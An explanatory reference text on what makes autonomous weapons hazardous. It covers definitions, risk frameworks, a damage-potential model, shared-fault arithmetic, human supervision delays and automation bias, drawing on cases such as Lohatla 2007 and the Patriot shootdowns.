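# What makes autonomous weapons hazardous: autonomy, adaptive learning, payload and range

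## Autonomous weapons and what makes them hazardous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Whether a weapon qualifies depends only on its "critical functions", which are selecting a target and applying force to it. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself does not qualify if a person still chooses each target and orders each strike. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a landmine meets the usual definition, even though it has no computer and cannot move. The definition therefore does not require artificial intelligence, though AI contributes a good deal to governments' current worries about these weapons.

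The operator or designer of an autonomous weapon describes in advance what counts as a target, and the weapon's sensors search for a match. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. A mistake in the description, a faulty sensor or a software error can then lead to an attack on something no person has looked at.

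### Who picks the target

A remotely piloted drone is easy to classify. It may be highly automated, but its operator can still make every decision about targets and force. Guided weapons are harder to classify because many of them continue to their targets after launch without anyone steering them.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars, and calls HARM semi-autonomous and the Harpy autonomous. HARM, a high-speed anti-radiation missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and its seeker covers a small area. Its crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar, and if they use it properly it will hit the intended one. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a single-use armed drone that can wait over an area before it attacks. It flies for more than two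 and a half hours and searches a wide area, so its crew needs only a rough idea of where radars might be. Nobody steers either weapon at the end, but a person chose the individual radar for HARM and could consider whether it stood in the middle of a town. The Harpy's crew can judge only whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable in general.

Lundgren and Wood draw the border differently, listing anti-radiation missiles, along with missile-defence systems, among the decades-old weapons that fit the usual definition. The disagreement is over whether a seeker "selects" a radar when it locks on to the only one in view. For questions of risk, Scharre's answer is more useful, because a fault can do little harm if the missile can find only what its crew aimed at.

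Three phrases describe what a person can still do after activating a weapon. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each step and waits for approval, so a person must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon goes on attacking unless a supervisor interrupts it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can watch the weapon and intervene in time. This arrangement between people and a machine can change while the hardware stays the same. In Scharre's example, a household thermostat runs unsupervised while its owner is out, but becomes a supervised system once the owner can watch and adjust it from a phone. Autonomous weapons, in the sense used here, are those with a human on the loop or out of it. A weapon with a human in the loop does not qualify, however sophisticated its software.

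Governments and scholars do not all define autonomous weapons this way. The definition above follows a 2023 directive of the US Department of Defense, which expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most commonly cited definition and adds that none is universally accepted. British doctrine in 2017 used a much narrower definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It also declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that Britain chose the definition to make this declaration possible. The Ministry of Defence has since softened the definition.

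A United Nations group of governmental experts, the CCW GGE on LAWS, has worked for years on "lethal" autonomous weapons. Its *Rolling Text* (2025) covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if an operator has set the parameters of the targets. The wording that the group agreed on in 2026, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, adds that the engagement results in loss of life. They doubt that the addition excludes much, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states agreed in November to two more years of talks, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

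*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, gives the most demanding definition considered here. It defines an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal, may also be able to change its own rules, and identifies, selects and attacks physical targets. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition condemns the weapons in advance. International law requires states to review a new weapon before they use it, and Lundgren and Wood see almost no prospect of adequately testing one that rewrites itself in service. Their objection is slightly overstated, because the definition makes rule-changing optional, so a weapon whose software stays fixed can still qualify. But it is still a good reason to leave learning out of the definition and treat it as a property that a given weapon may or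 may not have.

UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, says such disagreements over definitions arise because each definition is written for a different purpose and covers some concerns but omits others. The broad functional definition works well for examining accidents and errors because it includes old, simple weapons with decades of service and leaves open whether the new ones are better or worse.

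### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

How dangerous an autonomous weapon is depends on more than the weapon itself. In a 2025 paper in *Digital Society*, Blanchard and colleagues borrow a scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. They see the risks from autonomous weapons and climate change as alike, because both arise from several interacting factors and depend heavily on the setting. The scheme divides a risk into four parts.

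A hazard is any source or condition that could do harm. Exposure is the people and things within its reach, which for an autonomous weapon can include nearby civilians, the user's own ground troops, power plants, groundwater and data systems. Vulnerability is whatever makes them easier to harm. For example, soldiers may have too little training with the weapon or rely on it too much, and civilians may lack the means to leave. Response covers the measures that reduce the risk, such as fail-safe mechanisms, remote deactivation, limits on operating time, outside audits and rules on liability. Because exposure differs from place to place, the same weapon with the same fault is a small risk over empty sea and a large one over a town, even though the hazard is the same.

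Each part has its "drivers", the features that raise or lower the risk. Blanchard and colleagues name several for the hazard itself. They say autonomy matters because it determines how much human supervision the weapon has when it malfunctions or pursues a badly specified goal, and one malfunction can set off a chain of unintended attacks. The capacity to adapt, for instance through machine learning, may improve performance as conditions change, but it makes the weapon less predictable. The type and quantity of munitions in the payload also affect how dangerous the weapon is; a cluster munition is worse than one with a smaller blast radius. Weapons with long range and duration are more likely to operate for long periods without direct supervision, since distant operators have less time to respond and understand the situation less well.

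Two further entries concern the software that recognises targets. This software could reduce or increase civilian deaths, depending on how well it works. It also shares the common weaknesses of machine-learning systems. A model may fit its training data too closely or transfer badly from one task to another, and an adversary may tamper with its inputs or training data.

Blanchard and colleagues offer the drivers as a non-exhaustive illustration and base them on earlier literature. They report no experiment or count of accidents, and they do not estimate how much any driver adds to the risk. A munition with a wider blast endangers more people, other things being equal, almost by definition. But the claims that learning makes a weapon less predictable and that distance dulls an operator's awareness are empirical, and they may hold for some designs and not for others.

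The four parts also overlap in places. The scheme lists a long mission as a driver of hazard and a limit on operating time as a response, but both describe how many hours the weapon stays live. An assessor who scored them separately would count the same fact twice.

The scheme usefully separates how often a weapon goes wrong from how much it then destroys. Blanchard and colleagues observe that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if its impact were negligible, and they grade likelihood against severity in a risk matrix. Scharre had built his analysis on the same separation nine years earlier.

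### Probability of failure and damage potential

Scharre defines failure as any loss of the operator's control over an autonomous system, whatever the cause. An operator keeps control by predicting what the system will do in a given environment, and so using it only where it will behave as intended, and by correcting it when it misbehaves. The probability of failure is the likelihood that the system acts against the operator's intentions in a particular environment. The consequence of failure is the damage it could do there before the operator corrects it or it stops by itself.

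He calls that second quantity "damage potential". A weapon's damage potential depends on how dangerous each attack is, how long a person needs to correct a failure, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ordnance it carries, and how far it can reach. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of ordnance has far more damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

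Scharre gives no formula. The following one is this reference's own simplification of his idea:

D = min(M, r × t) × h

Here D is the damage potential, M the number of munitions the weapon carries, r the number of attacks it makes per minute, t the minutes from the start of the failure until the weapon is stopped, and h the expected harm from each wrong engagement, meaning an attack on something the operator did not intend to attack. The "min" term takes the smaller of two numbers because the weapon's munitions and the time available both limit how many attacks it can make. The formula assumes that each attack uses one munition, that attacks come at a steady rate, and that every attack after the failure begins is a wrong one. The value of h depends on exposure and vulnerability, so it is larger in a crowded street than on an empty plain. A separate quantity, p, is the probability that at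 least one wrong engagement happens during the mission.

Suppose that a drone carries six missiles and can attack once every five minutes, so r is 0.2 attacks per minute. If a supervisor stops it ten minutes after it begins to fail, it has had time for two attacks, and D is 2h. If nobody can stop it for an hour, it has time for twelve attacks but only enough missiles for six, so D is 6h. Delay beyond the first half hour makes no difference, because the drone has no missiles left. Quick supervision therefore prevents the most harm when a weapon carries a lot of ammunition. If the same drone needed approval before each strike, its operator could refuse the second after seeing the first go wrong, and D would be close to h.

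The last comparison comes from Scharre, though he gives no numbers. He imagines two recoverable drones that hunt radars with the same seeker and targeting software. One sends its data back and waits for approval before attacking, while the other attacks without approval. If the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars, the approval step limits the damage, but the unsupervised drone can keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition.

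The Harpy is riskier than HARM by both Scharre's account and the formula, but the two count the extra risk differently. Scharre gives the Harpy the greater damage potential, even if the warheads are of equal size, because it has a wider area and a longer time in which to find a wrong target. In the formula, however, M is 1 and D cannot exceed h for either weapon, because each carries a single warhead. The Harpy's long search raises p instead.

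Scharre's main conclusion is that an autonomous weapon may be more dangerous than a weapon under human control even if it fails less often. Whether it is depends on how much autonomy changes the probability of failure, p, and the damage per failure, D. If autonomy halves p and makes D six times as large, expected harm per mission, p × D, triples. If it cuts p to a tenth and D grows by the same factor of six, expected harm falls. Scharre grants that autonomous systems may do better than people under normal operating conditions, and he doesn't estimate p or D for any weapon. His argument does establish that a low failure rate alone cannot show that a weapon is safe.

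He adds a reason to expect rare but very large losses. Identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them, and with N of them in the field, the damage potential approaches N × D. People's mistakes vary more, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same bad misjudgment.

The formula is a poor measure of the harm from escalation. In a tense border area, an autonomous drone might fire on a real enemy radar when nobody wanted a war. Although the radar was the right type of target, the attack was still a wrong engagement because the operator did not intend it. The harm comes from how the other side responds, which estimates of blast and casualties leave out.

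All of this reasoning is about designs. According to Scharre, autonomous weapons generally did not exist when he wrote. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that armed forces already use them. But Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far a person took part in a given attack. Until it does, observers will struggle to measure p or t for weapons in combat.

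The four drivers mainly affect different quantities. In the table, "false targets" are objects that the weapon may mistake for valid targets.

| Hazard driver | What it chiefly moves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | p and t | Nobody checks each target before the attack, and a person may need longer to notice a failure and stop it |
| Learning | p, and how well anyone knows p | The software in use may no longer match the software that testers examined |
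| Payload | h and M | Larger munitions do more harm per attack, and a larger load permits more attacks |
| Range and duration | t, and the number of false targets met | Distance delays correction, and a longer search passes over more objects |

Learning does not necessarily raise p, since a weapon that adapts well may make fewer mistakes than it did when it entered service. But the estimate of p came from tests of an earlier version, and the weapon's operators may have no newer tests to show whether p has risen or fallen. A longer range raises p for the whole mission even if the error rate per object stays the same as in testing, because the weapon encounters more objects it could be wrong about.

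## Autonomy in choosing and attacking targets

An attack has roughly five steps: searching for targets, detecting an object, classifying it, selecting it for attack, and attacking it. A weapon can carry out some of these itself and leave the rest to a person. Leys (2018) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, thinks of autonomy in this way. A system may have a lot of control over one part of a mission and little over another, and this division may change during the mission. The hazard from its autonomy depends on which steps it carries out itself.

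### From search to attack

Scharre describes a hypothetical drone that hunts for radars. As it searches, it passes over many objects and could misidentify any of them. An operator who plans the route can keep the drone away from civilian radars and friendly units, but if the drone plans its own route, the operator can only guess what it will come across.

Next the drone has to detect something, which means picking a signal out of the background. Machines have done this for decades, and they produce false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missile launches after its satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no better sensor than the satellites. He reported a malfunction because he thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, a judgment about nuclear war that the system had no way to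 make.

Classification puts the detected object in a category, such as "enemy radar". If software classifies the object and shows the operator only the label, the operator can approve an attack without being able to check whether the label is right. Scharre counts approval as a safeguard only when the operator has enough information to make a real decision.

Selection is the decision to attack a particular object at a particular time. The software may correctly identify an enemy radar, but the radar may be beside a hospital, or the war may not have started. A person can take such facts into account, whereas a machine attacks whatever fits its target description unless its designers anticipated the exception and programmed it in. Delegating selection to a machine therefore adds a kind of error that even perfect classification would not prevent.

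The final seconds of an attack offer a last chance to stop it. On 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American F-15E crew launched a weapon at the reported coordinates of a Serbian radar. An officer on the aircraft steered it remotely using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed a church but nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar. Scharre uses the episode to show what people contribute. A weapon that flew to the coordinates without checking the target would have hit the church. But a weapon that searched for a radar might also have found none and turned away, so the case supports checking the target late in the attack more strongly than it supports having a human do the check.

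Armed forces are unlikely to hand over all five steps at once. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sketch a gradual path. At first a robot searches for enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. Later the robot starts the attack itself and the operator can only veto it. Later still it fires alone, and requests permission only when it predicts civilian harm above a set level. No weapon could make such a prediction in 2014, according to Anderson and colleagues. Even if one could, a wrong prediction could keep the operator from being consulted. If the software classifies a bus as an armoured vehicle, for example, it will predict no civilian deaths and will not request permission.

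People can make some judgements in advance. In *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, Mark Roorda describes how people settle legal, ethical and operational questions at each stage of the targeting process before they deploy a weapon. This works for facts that stay the same during the mission, but not for changes after launch, such as a bus arriving two hours later.

### Why navigation is a different hazard

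Faulty navigation can also kill. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The US Navy at first blamed the crew, but *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, reports that later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Scharre describes how all the onboard computers failed on eight F-22 fighters when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft.

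In both cases the danger was to the vehicle, its crew and anything in the way. A fault in target selection sends munitions at objects some distance away, which the weapon itself searches for. This fault is also harder to notice. A drone can detect that it has drifted off course by comparing its position with its planned route, but if it has classified a civilian radar as a military one, it may have no second source of information to reveal the mistake, and its software would record the attack as a success.

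The two kinds of autonomy can make each other more dangerous. Operators often try to keep an autonomous weapon safe by restricting where it goes, for instance by sending it only over empty sea. If its navigation fails and it drifts over a port, it will apply the same target description to a very different set of objects. If a drone sends back pictures and waits for approval, the operator might notice the port before approving an attack.

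### What an approval step can stop

Scharre separates three jobs an operator may do: making the weapon work, judging whether an attack is right, and stopping a weapon that has begun to fail. Automation can take over the first and leave the other two to people. Nobody has to steer a GPS-guided bomb, but a crew that can see the target and has a data link could still call off the attack.

Scharre's case for keeping an approval step rests mainly on the third job. He assumes that some weapons will fail whatever their makers do, and he does not claim that a person in the loop will prevent the first wrong engagement. The operator may learn of an error only after it happens, but the pause before the next attack gives them a chance to prevent more. A failing weapon can cause trouble even if it never fires, because troops would have to keep clear of it as they would of a minefield. Scharre credits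 John Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys commands.

The case for requiring approval before each attack is strongest when the fault recurs. In the previous section's formula for damage potential, every attack after the first failure is also wrong. If instead each later attack is wrong with probability q, a drone that fires all six of its missiles will make 1 + 5q wrong attacks on average, counting the first. If q is 1, as with a friendly vehicle type that the software always classifies as hostile, all six attacks are wrong. If q is 0.1, as with some rare interference, the average is 1.5, and approval prevents far fewer wrong attacks. The operator also has to learn of the first error before approving the second attack. If smoke hides the result or the report arrives late, the operator may approve several bad attacks in a row.

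Approval also takes time, and some defensive weapons have only seconds to fire. Leys cites the Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships against incoming missiles. Its crew can set it to fire automatically, since they could lose the ship while waiting for someone to approve the shot. Scharre's counter-example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and marks off the sky around them as a no-fire sector, and a person still confirms each target before the gun fires. So a fast defensive weapon can sometimes keep an approval step, though a person can check only so much in a few seconds.

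### Single-use drones and shared faults

A loitering munition such as the Harpy has only one warhead, so it cannot attack again after an error. The danger depends on the probability of a wrong engagement and the number of identical copies in the air. A person decides on each launch separately, so an operator who sees one Harpy go wrong can hold back those not yet launched. However, Scharre warns that it may be impossible to recall those already flying.

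Suppose an army launches ten single-use drones, each with a 5% chance of attacking the wrong thing. The expected number of wrong engagements is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5, whether the errors are independent or all come from one shared fault. But the two cases differ in how likely it is that none, some or all of the drones attack the wrong thing.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of drones that err | 0.5 | 0.5 |
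| Chance that at least one errs | about 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten err | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| Expected number that err if the operator launches one at a time and stops after the first error | about 0.4 | 0.05 |

If the drones' errors are independent, the chance that all ten go wrong is 0.05 to the tenth power. A shared fault means that either all ten go wrong or none does, so the army will see accidents less often, but each will be ten times as large. If harm grew in proportion to the number of errors, the expected harm would be the same in both cases. But ten drones hitting friendly troops within a minute could destroy a unit or persuade an enemy that a general attack has begun, which may be far more than ten times as bad as a single drone's error.

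The bottom row shows the effect of launching one drone at a time and checking the result before deciding about the next. A shared fault then causes at most one wrong engagement, and the expected number falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If errors are independent, this precaution helps little, because one drone's failure doesn't help predict the next. A shared fault does the most harm when the operator launches all ten drones together, with no chance to stop after the first error.

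Real faults usually fall between the columns, since a flaw may need particular conditions before it causes a failure. Several machines can also fail together without sharing a design flaw. In 2011, one tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, an example of what engineers call a common-mode failure.

### The South African gun accident of 2007

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun that newspapers called "computerised" killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 others during an exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament, describes the sequence of events. Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns, lined up 20 metres apart, were firing at ground targets. The gun on the far right stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others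 kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left, along the line of guns, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second.

Accounts of the burst differ. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, reported the next day that the gun had sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried in vain to stop it. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the minister told parliament the burst lasted one-eighth of a second. If either official duration is roughly right, nobody could have reacted before the burst was over.

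Suspicion fell on the software at once. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, quoted Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for air-defence artillery in the 1990s. He could not believe that the fault was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials, and had heard at the time that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control.

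According to *Lekota: Lohatla deaths were an accident* (Semono, 2008), the military board of inquiry instead found that a mechanical connection had broken between a selector lever in the hand-drive mechanism and the gearbox that turns the gun. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. The board recommended a redesign and a new round of acceptance tests.

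*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police both ruled out a software fault and human negligence. Young disagreed about the negligence, saying the information available to him suggested that the crew's gun lacked end-stops, which physically prevent a gun from turning outside a set arc. Outsiders could not easily settle the matter because the government did not publish the full report. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, an opposition party was still demanding the report from Lekota's successor and asking about the pins that should have limited the gun's arc of fire.

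The gun was in manual mode, in which the crew aims it and clamps the barrel in place, so it selected no target and was not acting as an autonomous weapon. The accident is therefore poor evidence about machines choosing whom to attack, but better evidence about speed and shared faults. An approval step cannot help once a burst lasting less than a second has begun, though a steel end-stop might have helped. The pin damage was a partly shared fault, present in about a fifth of the guns. A good recent record was little assurance of safety. Two days earlier, another battery had done the same exercise without an accident, with eight guns each firing between 500 and 800 rounds.

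### Normal accidents and avoidable ones

Better engineering could have prevented the deaths at Lohatla, but Scharre doubts that it can prevent every such failure. He relies on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents*. The theory applies to systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow holds that careful design and operation make accidents in such systems rarer but cannot eliminate them.

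The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. A pressure-release valve then opened as designed but stuck, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck one. Each fault was simple enough to prevent, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

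A weapon that pauses for approval is less tightly coupled, since the pause gives a person time to work out what is happening. Removing the pause makes the weapon more tightly coupled, like a nuclear reactor. An enemy is also looking for ways to make the weapon fail, which is not normally true of a power plant.

Modern weapons are complex, and their software can contain thousands of errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at those lower rates it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most may be harmless, but testers cannot try every combination of conditions to find the harmful ones. NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's software, but it used teams of engineers and had only about 500,000 lines to check.

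The word "inevitable" needs qualification. If a weapon has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a wrong engagement on each mission, the chance of at least one in 1,000 missions is about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to simple weapons. Normal accident theory adds a reason to distrust the 1-in-1,000 figure, because nobody can measure how often faults will combine in ways that nobody has thought of.

*Machine Failing* argues that the theory excuses designers too readily. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American Patriot air-defence system failed to intercept a missile because a timing error in its software had grown during long, continuous operation. The missile hit a barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. The failure was foreseeable, since specialists knew about the error and had written a correction. They gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without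 restarting it. The article blames a way of buying software in which users can comment only at the end, when changes are expensive. The unreported pin failure before Lohatla was a similar breakdown in communication, although it involved no software.

Some scholars have proposed "high reliability organisations" as a model for managing autonomous weapons. These organisations, such as the part of the US Navy that runs nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, have excellent safety records with dangerous technology. But *Machine Failing* notes that they stay safe partly because experienced people on the front line can depart from procedure when something looks wrong. An autonomous weapon has no such person at the moment of attack, so the navy's success may not carry over. The accident at Dhahran shows that some military accidents are preventable, but Scharre's argument requires only that a few are not.

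### Malfunctions that provoke further attacks

The failures described so far end when the weapon stops or runs out of munitions. Leys is concerned with failures that continue through the other side's response. One country's weapon might attack by mistake, and its rival's commanders might think the attack was deliberate. Or the two countries' autonomous weapons might react to each other before any commander understands what is happening. Neither side could then be certain when its own weapon would fire first, whether because of a glitch or because its software had developed a pre-emptive strike strategy that no commander had foreseen.

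Leys compares this to stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms respond to one another's sales faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. Scharre, who discusses the same crash, says its causes remain in dispute. Regulators first blamed one very large automated sale, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Stock exchanges now use "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too quickly. More than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. No comparable authority could halt fighting between two armies in a crisis.

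Making the weapons more predictable would help, but Leys thinks no army will make them perfectly predictable, because an enemy could exploit that. He also expects armies to learn little from experience, since each side will keep replacing its systems and old lessons may not apply to the new ones. Investigators could use a "black box" recorder to explain a malfunction, but the malfunction might already have started a war by then.

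This is reasoning by analogy, and Leys acknowledges that historical data on the effects of autonomous weapons are lacking. The analogy is also imperfect, because an algorithm can trade as long as it has money or shares, whereas two drones must come within range of each other and will soon use up their missiles. A runaway exchange between the machines alone would probably be short. The larger danger is that people on both sides then join in, and a single wrong engagement, even by a drone with one warhead, might be enough to cause that.

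### Soldiers' errors and machines' errors

All these hazards would matter less if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argued in 2015 that fighting robots could reduce civilian casualties and that calls for a ban were premature. Anderson and colleagues, who also oppose a ban, give several reasons to expect fewer civilian casualties. Panic and the desire for revenge make soldiers' mistakes worse, and human senses and thinking have limits. A side with no crew exposed to enemy fire is under less pressure to respond with greater force. A quicker attack also leaves less time for civilians to walk into the area. Some critics fear the loss of human compassion on the battlefield, but Anderson and colleagues reply that much of the law of war exists to restrain other emotions, such as fear and anger.

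Some of these benefits do not require a machine to select targets. A remotely piloted drone also keeps its crew out of danger, as Anderson and colleagues point out. To show the value of speed, they cite Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft were too slow and could not stay long enough to hit mobile vehicles in towns accurately. NATO responded by asking the United States for drones, including armed Predators, which people fly remotely. The claim about human judgement under stress is the part of the case that does support autonomous selection.

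In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to make such decisions. He thinks software might have helped him by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but that it cannot supply the judgement close combat demands, however much data and computing power it has.

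Ramos's experience can't prove that last claim, because no machine faced the same decision. It doesn't clearly support Arkin either. Ramos and his men must have been exhausted, but by his account the problem was that all the reports available to him pointed the same way. An autonomous weapon acting on those reports might well have fired too.

Single cases like this one do not yield an error rate, and any error rate depends heavily on the denominator. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Those shootdowns made up 18% of the system's 11 engagements, but a Pentagon task force estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and two is a minute fraction of that. The shootdowns also do not show whether people or machines err more, because both contributed to them.

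A fair test would give soldiers and machines the same task in the same surroundings and count wrong engagements per object encountered as well as per attack. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. A low error rate there would be almost no evidence of how they would perform on a city street. The test should also count deliberate crimes, which Scharre lists among the harms people do in war. A machine does not take revenge, but it would carry out a massacre if someone included the victims in its target description.

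The worst case matters as well as the average. Suppose that ten soldiers each have a 5% chance of a wrong engagement, and that ten drones each have a 2.5% chance, all of it from a single shared fault. The drones will make half as many wrong engagements on average (0.25 against 0.5), but they will also have a 2.5% chance of all going wrong together. For soldiers who err independently, that chance is practically zero. Soldiers are not fully independent, and Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners were wrong at the same moment. But their mistake stayed within one platoon, whereas a software fault can be present in every copy of a weapon.

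Finally, an autonomous weapon should be judged against the best available alternative, which is often a soldier with good software. In C-RAM, for example, software already keeps track of friendly aircraft and a person confirms the target. A fully autonomous version would have to do better than the two together, not just better than an unaided soldier.

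## Human supervision while the weapon operates

A supervisor on the loop can only interrupt attacks, so they must act faster than the weapon. This is difficult even when nobody is jamming the communication link and every stop command gets through.

### The parts of the delay

Scharre gives two reasons why a supervisor may be slow to correct a failing system. Messages take time to arrive, and a person takes time to realise that something is wrong and work out what to do. The whole delay is t in the formula for damage potential, and it has five parts:

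t = notice + understand + decide + send + obey

The supervisor has to notice something odd, understand that it is a fault, and decide to stop the weapon. The command then has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to carry it out.

Suppose a launcher with eight missiles starts to label friendly aircraft as hostile. The first wrong label appears on the supervisor's screen immediately. The launcher fires five seconds later and every five seconds after that. The times are invented for this example.

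| Part of the delay | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Noticing the label | 6 |
| Understanding that it is wrong | 7 |
| Deciding to stop the launcher | 3 |
| Sending the command | 1 |
| Launcher obeying | 1 |
| Total | 18 |

The launcher fires after 5, 10 and 15 seconds, so it fires three missiles before it stops. The first leaves before the supervisor has noticed the label. A better link would hardly help, because even if the stop command were sent and carried out instantly, stopping the launcher would still take 16 seconds and it would still fire three missiles. But if the launcher waited 20 seconds before each shot, the same supervisor could stop it before the first.

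The last part can take much longer than a second, and a missile already in flight may not obey at all.

Designers have to estimate the human parts of the delay, and their estimates can be badly wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of MCAS, stabilising software that Boeing added to its 737 MAX airliner. Boeing's hazard analysis assumed that pilots would respond in a certain way if the software activated when it should not. On three flights they responded differently, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had not explained the software well to pilots, but the crews were professionals trying to save their own lives, and a weapon designer has no better reason to assume that a supervisor will react as planned.

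### Automation bias and lapsed attention

The example also assumes that the supervisor disbelieves the label, but many people would believe it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong output. A supervisor who sees "hostile" on the screen and lets the launch go ahead makes an error of commission. If the supervisor keeps believing the labels, t never ends, and the launcher fires all eight missiles.

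A supervisor trusts a weapon too much only if they trust it more than its reliability justifies. If a weapon's labels are right 999 times in 1,000, a supervisor who agrees with nearly all of them is behaving sensibly, but gets almost no practice at disagreeing. Making a weapon more reliable lowers the probability of failure, p, but it may also make the supervisor slower to catch the failures that remain.

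A supervisor's attention can also lapse. Kahn and colleagues draw their evidence from cars whose drivers supervise software that steers and brakes. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. The first fatal American crash involving Autopilot happened weeks later. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road safety regulator later counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part.

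Without the number of miles driven, these crashes cannot show how often attention lapses. A soldier on watch also has training, orders and a superior, unlike a driver. But the soldier may monitor a system for many hours with nothing to do, and then have seconds to take over. Freedburg (2017), a journalist, blames that sudden switch from passive monitoring to active control for deaths involving Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets.

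The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows that paying attention may not be enough. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, despite the computer's stall warnings. They knew that something was wrong, but so many alerts arrived together that they could not work out what it was, and most of their delay was in understanding the problem.

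### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to CNAS (2017), the think tank that published Scharre's report. Three aircrew died in the incidents, which Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* dates to March and April 2003.

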